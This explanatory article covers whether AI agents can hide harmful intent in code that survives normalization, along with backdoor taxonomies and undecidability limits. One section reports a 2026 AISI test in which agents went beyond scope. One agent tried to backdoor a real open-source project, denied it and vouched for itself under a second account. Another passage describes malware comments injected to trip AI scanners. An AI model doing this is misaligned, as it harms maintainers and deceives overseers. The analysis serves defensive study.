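# Can an AI agent hide harmful intent in program structure that survives code normalization?

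## What code normalization removes and what it leaves

Code normalization rewrites a program into a standard form without changing what it does. A typical normalizer deletes comments, replaces the names the programmer chose with placeholders such as `v0` and `v1`, and prints the result in one fixed layout. In structure-only review, the reviewer judges a program from that output alone. Both the programmer and the reviewer may be either a person or a language model. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with little supervision, now write code that other models check.

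Normalization removes a program's wording but keeps its behaviour, so any harmful behaviour is still present in the code the reviewer reads. Whether an AI agent can hide that behaviour in the program's structure therefore depends on whether the reviewer can recognise it from structure alone.

### Wording and structure

A program's syntax is the arrangement of its symbols under the language's rules. Its semantics is what it does when it runs. Programs can differ in syntax but have the same semantics. For example, `x = x + 1` and `x += 1` both add one to a number.

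The Python function below is harmless and slightly untidy. It averages the readings above a floor and rounds the result to two decimal places.

```python
def mean_above(readings, floor):
    """Average the readings that exceed a floor."""
    total = 0; count = 0
    for r in readings:
        if floor < r:        # ignore low values
            total += r
            count = count + 0x1
    if False:
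        print("finished")
    return round( total/max(count,1), 2 )
```

Most normalizers begin by parsing the text into a syntax tree, a nested description of the program's parts. The function definition is at the top of this tree. It contains the descriptive string, two assignments, a loop, a conditional and a return statement, and the loop contains another conditional with two additions inside it. The tree omits spacing and, in Python, comments.

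A control-flow graph describes the order in which statements can run. Each node is a stretch of code that always runs from start to finish, and each arrow leads to a stretch that could run next. In the example, arrows run from the head of the loop to the test, then either through the additions or past them, and back to the head. Another arrow leads out of the loop towards the return statement. Data flow is the path that values take from where the program computes them to where it uses them. Each `r` that passes the test flows into `total`, and `total` and `count` flow into the answer. The value of `floor` affects the answer only by determining which readings are included.

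A builtin call is a call to a function that the language or its standard library supplies. The example has three, to `print`, `max` and `round`. Those names have fixed meanings in Python, so a normalizer usually leaves them unchanged.

### The passes of a normalizer

*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) describes a simple normalizer for Python. The normalizer removes comments, docstrings and type annotations, renames local variables, parameters and nested functions, and regenerates the code from its syntax tree. It keeps string literals, builtin and imported names, and attributes (the names after a dot). It also keeps the names of top-level functions, because the tests call those functions by name. Other tools also handle literals, equivalent statements and dead code.

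Normalization usually starts with layout, discarding spaces and line breaks that carry no meaning but keeping the order of the statements. In Python it must also keep the indentation, because that marks which lines belong to a loop. In the example, `total = 0; count = 0` becomes two lines and the return statement loses its stray spaces. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) cleaned their test programs by parsing each one and printing it back from the syntax tree, which also removed the comments.

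The comment pass erases `# ignore low values` and keeps every instruction. Docstrings, the strings that document a function just under its first line, need a separate rule because Python stores them in the syntax tree as ordinary strings. Documentation can be a large part of a program. Barkhordar and Thapa's normalizer cut the average solution by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 19.6 lines to 8.4.

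Renaming erases what the programmer's words suggest and keeps track of which variable is which. Every `total` becomes the same `v2`, so the data flow does not change. After these three passes the function reads:

```python
def f0(v0, v1):
    v2 = 0
    v3 = 0
    for v4 in v0:
        if v1 < v4:
            v2 += v4
            v3 = v3 + 0x1
    if False:
        print("finished")
    return round(v2 / max(v3, 1), 2)
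```

Renaming is safe only under certain conditions. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) require that control flow, data flow, operations, literals and the program's interactions with its environment all stay the same. They exclude names that a program looks up while it runs, and they check that the syntax trees before and after renaming are identical apart from the names. Even in the small function above, renaming the parameters would break a call such as `mean_above(readings=data, floor=5)`, which uses their names, unless the normalizer rewrites the call too.

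Literals are values written directly into the source. A cautious pass changes their spelling but keeps their value, so the hexadecimal `0x1` becomes `1`. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Faster Code Preprocessing for Vulnerability Detection* (Gonçalves, Silva and colleagues, 2025) presents SCoPE2, a tool for C and C++ that can also replace text strings with a generic token. This erases more wording, but it changes the program's behaviour whenever the string reaches a user or a file, and then it no longer fits the definition of normalization. In the example, `print("finished")` can safely become `print("S")` only because the line never runs.

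Keeping strings has a price as well, because misleading text can sit in a printed message as easily as in a comment. Lam and colleagues asked 17 language models to predict what short programs would output. Misleading comments lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on average, and misleading printed messages lowered it by 13.3. Deleting comments stops only the former. (The models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well behind current ones, and they answered without step-by-step reasoning.)

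A further pass rewrites statements that do the same thing into one form. Here it turns `v3 = v3 + 1` into `v3 += 1` and `v1 < v4` into `v4 > v1`. This removes the programmer's choice of phrasing but keeps the computation. *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2022) describes a general method that scores each program by features such as its number of `for` loops, then applies rewrites that lower the score until none are left. This method turns `for` loops into `while` loops. *Robustness of AI Models in Software Vulnerability Detection* (Gonçalves, 2025) uses the same rewrite to produce test cases meant to confuse a model. A rewrite normalizes code only if it brings different variants to the same form.

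Dead code is code that cannot run or whose result nothing uses. Removing it erases clutter and keeps everything that can affect the outcome. The `if False:` block is an easy case, since the condition is false on its face. With less obvious conditions a normalizer can remove only what it can prove dead, and the rest stays. The finished text is:

```python
def f0(v0, v1):
    v2 = 0
    v3 = 0
    for v4 in v0:
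        if v4 > v1:
            v2 += v4
            v3 += 1
    return round(v2 / max(v3, 1), 2)
```

The first and last versions both return 9.0 when given the readings 3, 10 and 8 and a floor of 5. The loop, the comparison, the additions, the division and the calls to `max` and `round` all remain, so a patient reader can still work out that the function averages the items above a threshold. But the reader can no longer tell that the items are readings or what the author meant the threshold to do. Normalization preserves control flow, arithmetic and builtin calls because they make up the program's behaviour, and altering them carelessly would break the program. It therefore also preserves harmful behaviour expressed in them.

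Real normalizers preserve program behaviour well, but they can have bugs. Barkhordar and Thapa normalized solutions to MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and reran the tests. For all five main models in the study, every solution that had passed still passed, and every one that had failed still failed. They got this result after fixing two bugs in the normalizer. An early version missed some names, and the next broke imports inside function bodies. Four of the 3,084 solutions could not be parsed, and the normalizer removed only their comments and docstrings. A reviewer who relies on normalized code therefore needs to know which files went through every normalization step.

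The same study suggests how much of the variety in short programs is wording. In three pairings of models, at most 2% of the paired solutions were identical before normalization, and between 26% and 33% became identical after it, even though the study's normalizer lacks the passes for equivalent statements and dead code.

### Why anyone normalizes

Names and comments usually help a reader, but they can be wrong, through neglect or by design. Because the running program seldom depends on them, someone who wants to mislead a reviewer can change them without changing what the program does.

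WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* (2026), published on the news site of the security company ESET, describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The case came to light in September 2026, when ESET's researchers found a comment in the script that was, in effect, addressed to AI scanners. The comment does nothing when the script runs. It was meant to trigger a language model's safety refusals, so that the model would stop its analysis before it reached the malicious part. WeLiveSecurity classes this as a very simple attempt at prompt injection, which means feeding instructions or other manipulative text to a model through the material it is examining. A normalizer that strips comments removes this text before any model sees the file, and it can do so with an ordinary parser, which the text cannot influence.

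How often such comments succeed is less certain. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (2026) tested eight models on 100 vulnerable code samples and found adversarial comments less effective than one might expect. This seems to conflict with the 13-point loss in *CodeCrash*, but the models there had to trace a program to its exact output rather than spot a vulnerability.

Function names alone can mislead a model about what code does. Shen and colleagues replaced functions' names with those of unrelated functions and left the rest of the code unchanged. The models' answers often shifted towards what the new names suggested, and the prompts and extra training that the researchers tried did not eliminate the effect. The larger models they tested included GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, so the size of the effect in today's models is uncertain. A later section covers what reviewers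 lose when normalization removes helpful names.

Models may be swayed by a program's wording even when told to disregard it. Barkhordar and Thapa showed models two solutions to the same exercise and asked which was better, telling them to ignore comments and formatting unless these affected correctness. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared its own code with DeepSeek-V3's, it chose the documented solution in 84% of the pairs where only one had a docstring. It also chose its own solution about 12 percentage points more often than a neutral model did, but this preference disappeared when the code was normalized.

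Developers of vulnerability detectors normalize training data for a related reason. *On the Effectiveness of Instruction-Tuning Local LLMs for Identifying Software Vulnerabilities* (2025) removed comments before training because they can hint at the type of flaw the model must find. Gonçalves and colleagues trained on a collection cleaned partly through earlier normalization, which had exposed near-identical functions with different names and contradictory labels.

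A normalizer doesn't change text outside the program. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) kept the code fixed and varied the stated author, the phrasing of the task or the verdict of an earlier scan. All eight models they tested shifted their judgements. The average effect, measured as the gap between reassuring and alarming versions, was 33.2% for phrasing, 23.5% for an earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author. The wording changed how readily the models raised an alarm but didn't make them better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. A structure-only review therefore has to withhold this text in a separate step.

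### Normalization as a defence for code models

Code models are machine-learning models for tasks such as finding vulnerabilities or identifying a program's author. Many of them change their answer after a semantics-preserving transformation, which changes the code's text but not its behaviour. An adversarial attack is a search for a transformation that changes the model's answer. Studies of normalization as a defence measure whether the answer stays the same under attack, which is a narrower question than whether a reviewer would recognise harm in unfamiliar structure.

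Wang and colleagues call the output of a normalizer the program's normal form. They reason that if the original and altered programs have the same normal form, the model receives the same input for both and gives the same answer. The more programs a normalizer reduces to the same normal form, the more attacks it defeats, but the less information it leaves for the model. A normalizer that turned every program into the same text would be immune to attack but useless, because the model couldn't tell any programs apart.

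In the paper's main experiment, a neural network had to identify which of 204 programmers wrote a piece of C++. Normalization lowered its accuracy on unaltered code from 88.4% to 78.7%, but raised its accuracy under attack from 21.1% to 73.7%. Authorship is a harsh test because the normalizer erases personal style, which the network needs as evidence. A detector of harmful code should lose less accuracy. The paper also tested a malware detector that merged the interchangeable system calls in each of nearly 2,000 groups and trained on altered examples. Under attack, it missed 5.5% of malware, while an undefended detector missed all of it. It wrongly flagged 11.9% of harmless programs, compared with 10.0% for the undefended detector.

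The later paper *CoDefense* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) normalizes both the training data and the code the model is asked to judge. Across 27 combinations of attack, model and task, this method stopped 95.33% of attacks on average. It also took far less time than adversarial training, the usual alternative, in which the model learns from altered examples.

*UNICODE* (2025) tries to recover some of the lost information. Its method, UniCode (unrelated to the character standard), replaces all names with placeholders and then has a language model write new, meaningful names from the context. It gave the best defence in 82.22% of the cases tested. However, the new names are guesses, and a bad guess can put misleading wording back into the code a reviewer reads.

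Normalization lowered detection performance only slightly when Gonçalves used SCoPE2 to process C and C++ functions before a 1.23-billion-parameter LLaMA model classified them as vulnerable or not. Performance was measured by F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of vulnerable functions the model finds. Attacks lowered the score from 66% to 59%, and further training on altered code brought it back to 65%. Adding the normalizer to that retrained model gave 63%, but an attacker then gains nothing by renaming variables or functions. The two-point gap could be chance, since the test set had only about 1,000 functions, or it could come from the last round of training, which used code with only half of the variable names replaced. SCoPE2 handled 1,000 functions in six seconds, so processing time is hardly an obstacle.

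Normalization protects only against the transformations it covers. Wang and colleagues' normalizer covered 35 of the 42 transformations in the attacker's toolkit. When the attacker knew about the normalizer but used only those 35, the authorship network still scored 71.2%. With all 42 available, the score fell to 49.9%, because the attacker's search mostly used the seven that the normalizer did not handle.

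## What harmful intent in a program means

A program has no intentions of its own, so "harmful intent in a program" can mean several things. It can mean harmful behaviour, such as deleting records that someone needs, or a flaw that allows harm nobody planned. Often it means the intent of the author, who may be a person or an AI agent. It can also mean a hidden signal, which is information the author passes to a reader by choosing among programs that behave identically.

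Harmful intent, harmful behaviour, flaws and hidden signals can each occur without the others. An author who means harm may write a program that does none, and a well-meaning author may write one that wipes a disk. Harmful behaviour and flaws are visible in the code to a reviewer who can recognise them, but the code gives only indirect evidence of the author's intent. A hidden signal may have no effect when the program runs.

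### The same code in different settings

The normalized routine below deletes old files.

```python
def f0(v0, v1):
    for v2 in v0.iterdir():
        if v2.is_file() and v2.stat().st_mtime < v1:
            v2.unlink()
```

Here `v0` is a folder and `v1` is a time. The loop goes through the folder and uses the library function `unlink` to delete every file last changed before that time. A reviewer can work all of this out from the structure and the library names that the normalizer kept.

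A photo editor might use the routine to delete previews that it can easily make again, and its users would want that. A clinic might store patient records in a similar folder, and there the same four lines could destroy records that it must keep for ten years. The two uses differ in which folder the caller supplies and in what the owner of the files has agreed to.

Now suppose the clinic does want to delete records once they are ten years old. The calling code should pass a cutoff time of ten years ago. A careless programmer who passes the current time instead erases the whole archive, and a saboteur can write the same call on purpose. A reviewer who knows the ten-year rule can catch the wrong cutoff without knowing whether it was deliberate.

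The routine could also carry a hidden signal. Its test could be written as `v1 > v2.stat().st_mtime` instead, and two people who had agreed on a code could use the order of the comparison to mean yes or no. The routine would remove the same files either way. A normalizer that puts all comparisons into one form would erase this signal. A later section covers how well such signals survive rewriting in general. The nearest older idea is the covert channel. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) defines it as a communication path that a system's designers did not intend as one. A covert channel carries information while programs run, for instance through the timing of their activity, whereas a hidden signal is in the program text.

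### Definitions of flaws and backdoors

Landwehr and colleagues count any part of a program as a security flaw if it could make the system break its own security rules, so whether something is a flaw depends on those rules. For example, letting users install their own programs seems unsafe in an air traffic control system, but it would seem absurd to forbid people from doing so on their own personal computers.

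The taxonomy sorts flaws by how they got into the program. Inadvertent flaws are mistakes, such as failing to check input. Intentional flaws can be malicious or non-malicious. The malicious ones include Trojan horses, which pose as useful programs but abuse the user's rights; trapdoors, which are hidden code that lets someone past the normal security checks; and logic bombs, which lie dormant until a certain date or event. A non-malicious intentional flaw comes from a feature that someone added knowingly for an ordinary reason. For example, a remote debugging tool may also give an intruder a way in.

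Of the 50 documented flaws in the paper's appendix, 32 were inadvertent, 10 were malicious and 8 were intentional but non-malicious. These cases are not a representative sample, according to the paper. The last eight still matter to a reviewer because they show that a programmer can deliberately introduce a dangerous flaw without meaning harm.

*A Software Flaw Taxonomy* repeats an objection to this classification by a researcher named Howard, who held that viruses and Trojan horses do not belong in a list of flaws. On this view, harmful code is separate from the flaw, which is the defect in the system that lets the code do harm, and a reviewer may be looking for either.

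Landwehr and colleagues concede that "characterizing intention is tricky", but they expect the distinction between malicious and inadvertent flaws to work in practice because people rarely write a Trojan horse by accident. This argument is convincing for conspicuous malice but less convincing for a small error that happens to help an attacker.

In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon (2018) define a backdoor as an intentional construct that compromises a system's expected security by giving access to otherwise privileged functions or information. It has four parts: an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state. The input source is where the activating input comes from, such as a network connection or the system clock. The trigger is the condition that the input must meet. The payload is whatever then moves the system into the privileged state, where the attacker has access that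 normal checks would have refused.

Thomas and Francillon bring intent into the definition by comparing several views of the same system. They model each view as a finite-state machine, a set of states and the conditions for moving between them. The developer's machine describes the system as its developer understands it, the actual machine describes the program as it is, and the expected machine describes what the user believes it to be. An analyst who takes the program apart builds a fourth, the reverse-engineered machine. A backdoor is present, at least in part, in the developer's machine and the actual machine but absent from the expected one.

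The decisive detail is how the program gets from trigger to payload. If the program contains that step openly, as when it compares a password with a secret master password and lets the user in, the step is explicit. If the attacker can get there only by exploiting what looks like a bug, it is non-explicit. This gives three classes:

| Class | Step from trigger to payload | In the developer's view? | In the actual program? | Expected by the user? |
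|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional backdoor | Explicit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deniable backdoor | Looks like a bug | Cannot be settled | Yes | No |
| Accidental vulnerability | Looks like a bug | No | Yes | No |

A deniable backdoor and an accidental vulnerability differ only in the developer's intent, which an analyst cannot observe, so Thomas and Francillon conclude that the two cannot be distinguished on technical grounds. Other kinds of evidence can help tell them apart. Version control logs can show who inserted code and when, as they did after a failed attempt to put a backdoor into the Linux kernel in 2003. For software that comes without source code, an analyst can compare successive releases and ask whether the change had a legitimate reason. Code that only raises someone's privileges and never runs in normal use is also suspicious. None of this proves intent, since it all relies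 on human judgement.

Thomas and Francillon applied the scheme to eleven real backdoors, many of them in home routers, and found that every one had an explicit step from trigger to payload and none was deniable. This is only weak evidence that deniable backdoors are rare, because one that everyone took for a bug would not appear on a list of known backdoors. Their one deniable example was a demonstration built by other researchers.

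Even an explicit step does not prove malice, although the label "intentional backdoor" suggests it. Manufacturers often describe such code as leftover debugging functions or as a way to update settings. That may be true, in which case the code belongs in Landwehr and colleagues' non-malicious category. Zdziarski (2016) sets a stricter test in *Backdoor*, counting a mechanism as a backdoor only if it meets conditions of intent, consent and access. But consent is no more visible in a program's structure than intent is. The same code can provide a remote login whether the owner asked for it or has never heard of it.

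### A contest and a real backdoor

The Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to solve a simple data-processing problem in C, with code as clear and innocent-looking as possible, while making the program misbehave in a specific way. Past themes included miscounting votes and leaking information to an eavesdropper. The main goal was to get past visual inspection by other programmers. A good entry looked like an honest mistake, so its author could deny any harmful intent. Scott Craver of Binghamton University hosted the contest, and *International contest asks hackers to write 'evil' code* (2015) says it was meant to raise awareness rather than encourage bad conduct.

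The contest entries don't fit either set of definitions well. Contestants put the faults in deliberately but meant no harm, so the faults are intentional without being malicious in the ordinary sense. A program that leaks secrets can count as a backdoor under Thomas and Francillon's definition, but one that only miscounts votes does not, because it gives nobody privileged access, even though it could do great damage. Readers know the faults are deliberate only because the programs are contest entries. If the same code turned up in an ordinary project, a reviewer could reasonably report it as a bug.

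The contest shows that skilled people can write harmful code that looks like a mistake, but not how often reviewers miss such code. The organisers chose C partly because it lets programmers do so many dangerous things, so the results may not apply to stricter languages.

In March 2024, Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. He had noticed that remote logins on a test machine were using too much processor time and traced the cause to a recent version of the tools. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had done useful work on the project for more than two years and had become one of its maintainers. The backdoor gave access to anyone who held a particular secret key.

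This was an intentional backdoor by Thomas and Francillon's test. Once analysts had recovered the code, they could follow an explicit path from the trigger to the payload, and no ordinary bug gives access only to the holder of a single key. The code did not reveal who Jia Tan was or whom, if anyone, Tan was working for.

The backdoor also escaped normal review because much of it lay outside the ordinary source files, in files presented as test data and in build instructions that came with the release packages. The normalizer would have skipped those files, so a reviewer who received only its output would have missed most of the backdoor. Landwehr and colleagues had pointed out a related gap thirty years earlier. They called object code, the machine-readable form of a program, a good hiding place for malicious flaws because it is so hard for people to read.

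The contest and XZ Utils both suggest that structure can be good evidence of what a program does but seldom shows conclusively what its author wanted. Structure-only review makes intent even harder to judge, because the reviewer does not see the comments in which an author explains a change and may not see the version history that Thomas and Francillon rely on. The reviewer does better to ask whether the code can do anything that its specification forbids. That question requires a specification, and even with one, no method can answer it for every possible program, as the next section explains.

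### The July 2026 incident

On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed that AI agents had taken harmful actions against real people between 25 and 28 July, during one of its evaluations. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a cyber range, a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models on two ranges, and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

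The test conditions were unusually permissive. To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity. The public cannot use the models in this form. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. AISI notes that this mistake does not explain all the misbehavior, which also occurred in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents either to deceive anyone or to avoid doing so.

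In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent wrongly concluded that it could reach its target through a real open-source project on GitHub that had no connection with the test. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code accepted. It proposed a change that combined the malicious code with a working bug fix.

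A bystander read the change and publicly warned the maintainer. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies him as Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. The agent denied the charge, rewrote the record of its change, and used a second account to vouch for its own work. Demir began to doubt his conclusion, then ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with help from Anthropic's Claude, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer refused the change. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

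The agent claimed that the malicious code was accidentally left over from private testing. Landwehr and colleagues describe real flaws caused by programmers forgetting to remove test code, so the excuse was plausible, but this code's behaviour was too explicit for it to hold up. If the agent had written something closer to an ordinary bug, Demir could still have shown that the code was dangerous but would have found it much harder to show that it was deliberate.

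AISI could read the model's written reasoning, which is evidence of intent that reviewers of human work rarely get. It still could not say for certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. The agent plainly meant to get malicious code accepted, but it is less clear whether it meant to harm real people, since it sometimes described them as characters in the exercise.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study by AISI researchers, weakens that excuse. The researchers replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access. They stopped the model just before it submitted the malicious change, edited the summary of its earlier work, and let it continue. The edits added that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked directly,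 that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Yet when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every observed sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 was the most pronounced case, but six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. In separate simulations, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

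A model's reasoning also doesn't always reveal its intent. In the replays, the reasoning explicitly addressed real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often justified itself with bad arguments. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although human programmers use such assistants too.

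The incident is strong evidence that a capable agent can be willing to hide harmful code. Under these conditions, the agent tried to slip malicious code into a real project without anyone asking it to, and worked to conceal it. Much of the concealment relied on deceiving people with a useful fix, false identities and reassuring comments. The agent went through three versions of the malicious code, replacing each one after a reader caught it. Nobody normalized the change before reading it, so the case did not test whether harmful structure can get past a structure-only review.

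## What normalization can guarantee in theory

Normalization cannot remove harm, because a correct normalizer leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, including any harmful behaviour.

In the first premise, "behaviour" normally means what a program returns and what it does to files, screens and networks. It excludes running time, which can change when a normalizer deletes an unused calculation. The second premise does not cover hidden signals, which a correct normalizer may well erase.

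Two ideal tools would ensure that the reviewer notices the harm. One is a normalizer that reduces all programs with the same behaviour to one canonical form, so that a reviewer who had recognised a harmful behaviour once would recognise it however the author wrote it. The other is a checker that correctly reports whether any given program does something forbidden. Computability theory, the study of what programs can compute, shows that neither tool can work for all programs.

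### Why no normalizer finds a canonical form for every program

Suppose a normalizer N always finishes and meets two conditions for all programs P and Q:

1. N(P) behaves exactly as P does.
2. If P and Q behave alike, N(P) and N(Q) are the same text, character for character.

We could then decide whether any two programs P and Q are equivalent by normalizing both with N and comparing the results. If the results are the same text, P and Q both behave like that text by condition 1, so they behave like each other. If the results differ, P and Q do not behave alike, by condition 2.

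No normalizer can convert all programs with the same behavior to the same form, because it could then be used to solve the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose `halts(p, x)` could do this. A second program could then take a program `p` and run `halts(p, p)` to check whether `p` stops when given its own text. It would loop forever if the answer is yes and stop if the answer is no. Given its own text, this second program would stop exactly when it does not stop, so `halts` cannot exist.

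To carry this over to equivalence, take any program `M` and input `w`, and write two small functions:

```python
def a(n):
    return 1 if stops_within(M, w, n) else 0

def b(n):
    return 0
```

`stops_within` runs `M` on `w` for at most `n` steps and checks whether `M` has finished. If `M` never stops, `a` and `b` both return 0 for every `n`. If `M` stops after a million steps, `a(1000000)` returns 1 and `b(1000000)` returns 0. The two functions therefore behave alike exactly when `M` never stops on `w`, so a program that decides equivalence would also solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so no normalizer can meet both conditions.

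Both functions always finish, so the difficulty arises even without programs that run forever. Even a language in which every loop's limit is fixed before the loop starts can express `a`, and no normalizer can find canonical forms for all its programs either.

Canonical forms exist mathematically. One choice is the shortest program with a given behaviour, or the alphabetically first if several are equally short. But no method always finds it. A real normalizer meets condition 1 but fails condition 2. It fails for infinitely many pairs of programs, because a lookup table could handle a finite list of exceptions. Extra passes give more variants the same form, but never all of them.

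A match between normalized programs is still good evidence that they do the same thing, because a correct normalizer turns two programs into the same text only if they are equivalent. A mismatch doesn't show whether they are equivalent. Many of the paired solutions that still differed after Barkhordar and Thapa normalized them probably did the same thing, since they solved the same exercises.

### Rice's theorem and virus detection

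Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result from comparing programs to checking individual programs. If some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, such as ever printing the word "hello", no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

The proof again uses the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints "hello". For any program `M` and input `w`, we can build a new program that runs `M` on `w` with its output switched off, then prints "hello". The new program prints "hello" exactly when `M` stops on `w`, so the checker would solve the halting problem. The same construction works with any forbidden action in place of printing.

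The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text. A simple search can show whether a normalized file contains a direct call to `unlink`, the function that deleted files in the earlier example. It is harder to determine whether the program ever reaches that call and which files it then deletes.

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, applied this kind of reasoning to viruses, meaning programs that modify other programs to include a possibly altered copy of themselves. Suppose a detector D could always determine from a program's text whether it is a virus. Then a program could run D on itself and infect others only if D's answer was "not a virus". D would be wrong about this program whichever answer it gave, because the program infects nothing if D classifies it as a virus and spreads if D does not.

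Cohen proved in a similar way that no procedure can always tell whether two versions of a program are equivalent. His proof uses two versions that each run the procedure on the pair. If the verdict is "equivalent", one prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they differ. If the verdict is "different", neither prints anything, so they are equivalent.

Monitoring a program's behaviour instead of reading its code does not avoid the problem. Cohen pointed out that a compiler that compiles a new version of itself fits the definition of a virus, even though its users want it to do this. A monitor would have to separate legitimate from illegitimate uses of the same operation, and this can depend on inputs that are themselves programs. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur's review of such results lists several other undecidable problems, which no program can solve correctly in every case. One is detecting behaviour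 that starts only when triggered, as in Thomas and Francillon's backdoors.

### What the theorems leave possible

Code review can still be useful despite these theorems, which show that every checker fails on some program, but not that it fails on the program under review. Cohen noted that any particular virus can be detected by a suitable scheme, although any particular scheme can also be evaded by a suitable virus. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, concludes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that defenders should look for methods that work well in practice. This is less reassuring for code whose author is looking for cases the checker gets wrong than for ordinary code.

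Unlike the imaginary checker in the theorems, a reviewer can also reject a program without knowing whether it is harmful. A reviewer that accepts only programs it can prove harmless will never accept a harmful one, provided its proofs are right. But it must reject some harmless programs, since otherwise it would be the perfect checker that Rice's theorem rules out. The theorem does not determine how many of the programs people actually write would be wrongly rejected. Cohen proposed a looser compromise that tolerates both false alarms and some missed viruses in order to catch a large number of them.

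Blunt rules for rejecting code can block many harmless programs. In *Use of Cryptography in Malware Obfuscation*, Asghar, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to recognise compiled programs that use encryption to hide their contents. It flagged 10.9% of 200,000 malware samples and 6.5% of 200,000 harmless ones. Some of these flags must be wrong, since the classifier was 92.4% accurate in testing. Even so, a rule against such programs would evidently miss most malware and block many harmless programs. The rule might do less harm when applied to source code from an AI agent, because the reviewer can send the code back and ask for a plainer version.

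Another option is to restrict the language. If a language has no instruction for deleting files and no way to call outside code, no program in it can delete a file, so the reviewer only has to check that the program is written in that language. The Linux kernel lets users run small programs inside it, but it restricts them to a limited instruction set called eBPF and rejects any that its verifier cannot establish are safe.

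The theorems assume unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle a checker could follow a program through all of them. But one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, far more than any computer could visit.

### Where canonical forms exist and what they cost

For some limited classes of program, a computer can find canonical forms. The simplest case is a Boolean function, which takes a fixed number of true-or-false inputs and returns true or false. Its truth table, which lists the answer for every combination of inputs in a fixed order, is a canonical form, so two Boolean functions are equivalent exactly when their tables match. For example, `a and (b or c)` and `(a and b) or (a and c)` look different, but both give 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 for the eight combinations of their three inputs.

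Every extra input bit doubles the size of the truth table, so a function with n input bits needs 2^n rows. Testing whether one 32-bit number is larger than another involves 64 input bits, and a computer that filled in a billion rows a second would need about 585 years to write out that table. Shorter canonical forms work well for many Boolean functions but become exponentially large for others.

Polynomials show the same trade-off. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022), in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, give the example (x + y)^16 − (x − y)^16. Expanding it and collecting terms gives a canonical form with eight terms, starting with 32x^15y. Every other way of writing the polynomial reduces to the same eight terms, but the original expression is shorter and quicker to compute. With many variables, the expanded form can be exponentially longer than the original, often too long to write down.

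There is probably no fast method for putting every Boolean circuit into canonical form. Such a method could also quickly tell whether some input makes a circuit return true, by comparing the circuit's canonical form with that of a circuit that always returns false. That would give fast solutions to all the problems in the class NP, which most researchers believe is impossible. A structure-only reviewer might use canonical forms for small pieces of a program, such as a condition with five variables, but not for a whole program.

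### Guarantees for a stated class of changes

A normalizer or detector can still have a proven guarantee if the guarantee is limited to specified program transformations. *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection* (Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2007) defines such guarantees for a detector that receives a program P and a known piece of malware M, and must decide whether P contains M or a disguised version of it. The detector is complete for a transformation O if it raises an alarm whenever P contains O(M), the transformed malware, so it never misses malware disguised by O. It is sound for O if it raises an alarm only when P contains O(M), so it produces no false alarms. Completeness alone is easy to achieve, since a detector that flags every program is complete.

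The definitions also let a proof assume perfect helper tools, which the paper calls oracles. One oracle supplies an exact control-flow graph, and another decides whether a value stays the same across a stretch of code, which no real tool can always do. Such a proof shows that the detector's design is right, but a working version can still fail where its tools fail.

Dalla Preda and colleagues compare programs by their traces, the sequences of states a program passes through when it runs. They ignore the instructions and keep only the effects on memory. They call a transformation conservative if it keeps the original effects in their original order, even if it adds steps. For all conservative transformations, an idealised detector that looks for a malicious program's effects inside another program's traces is both sound and complete, meaning it raises no false alarms and misses no infected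 programs.

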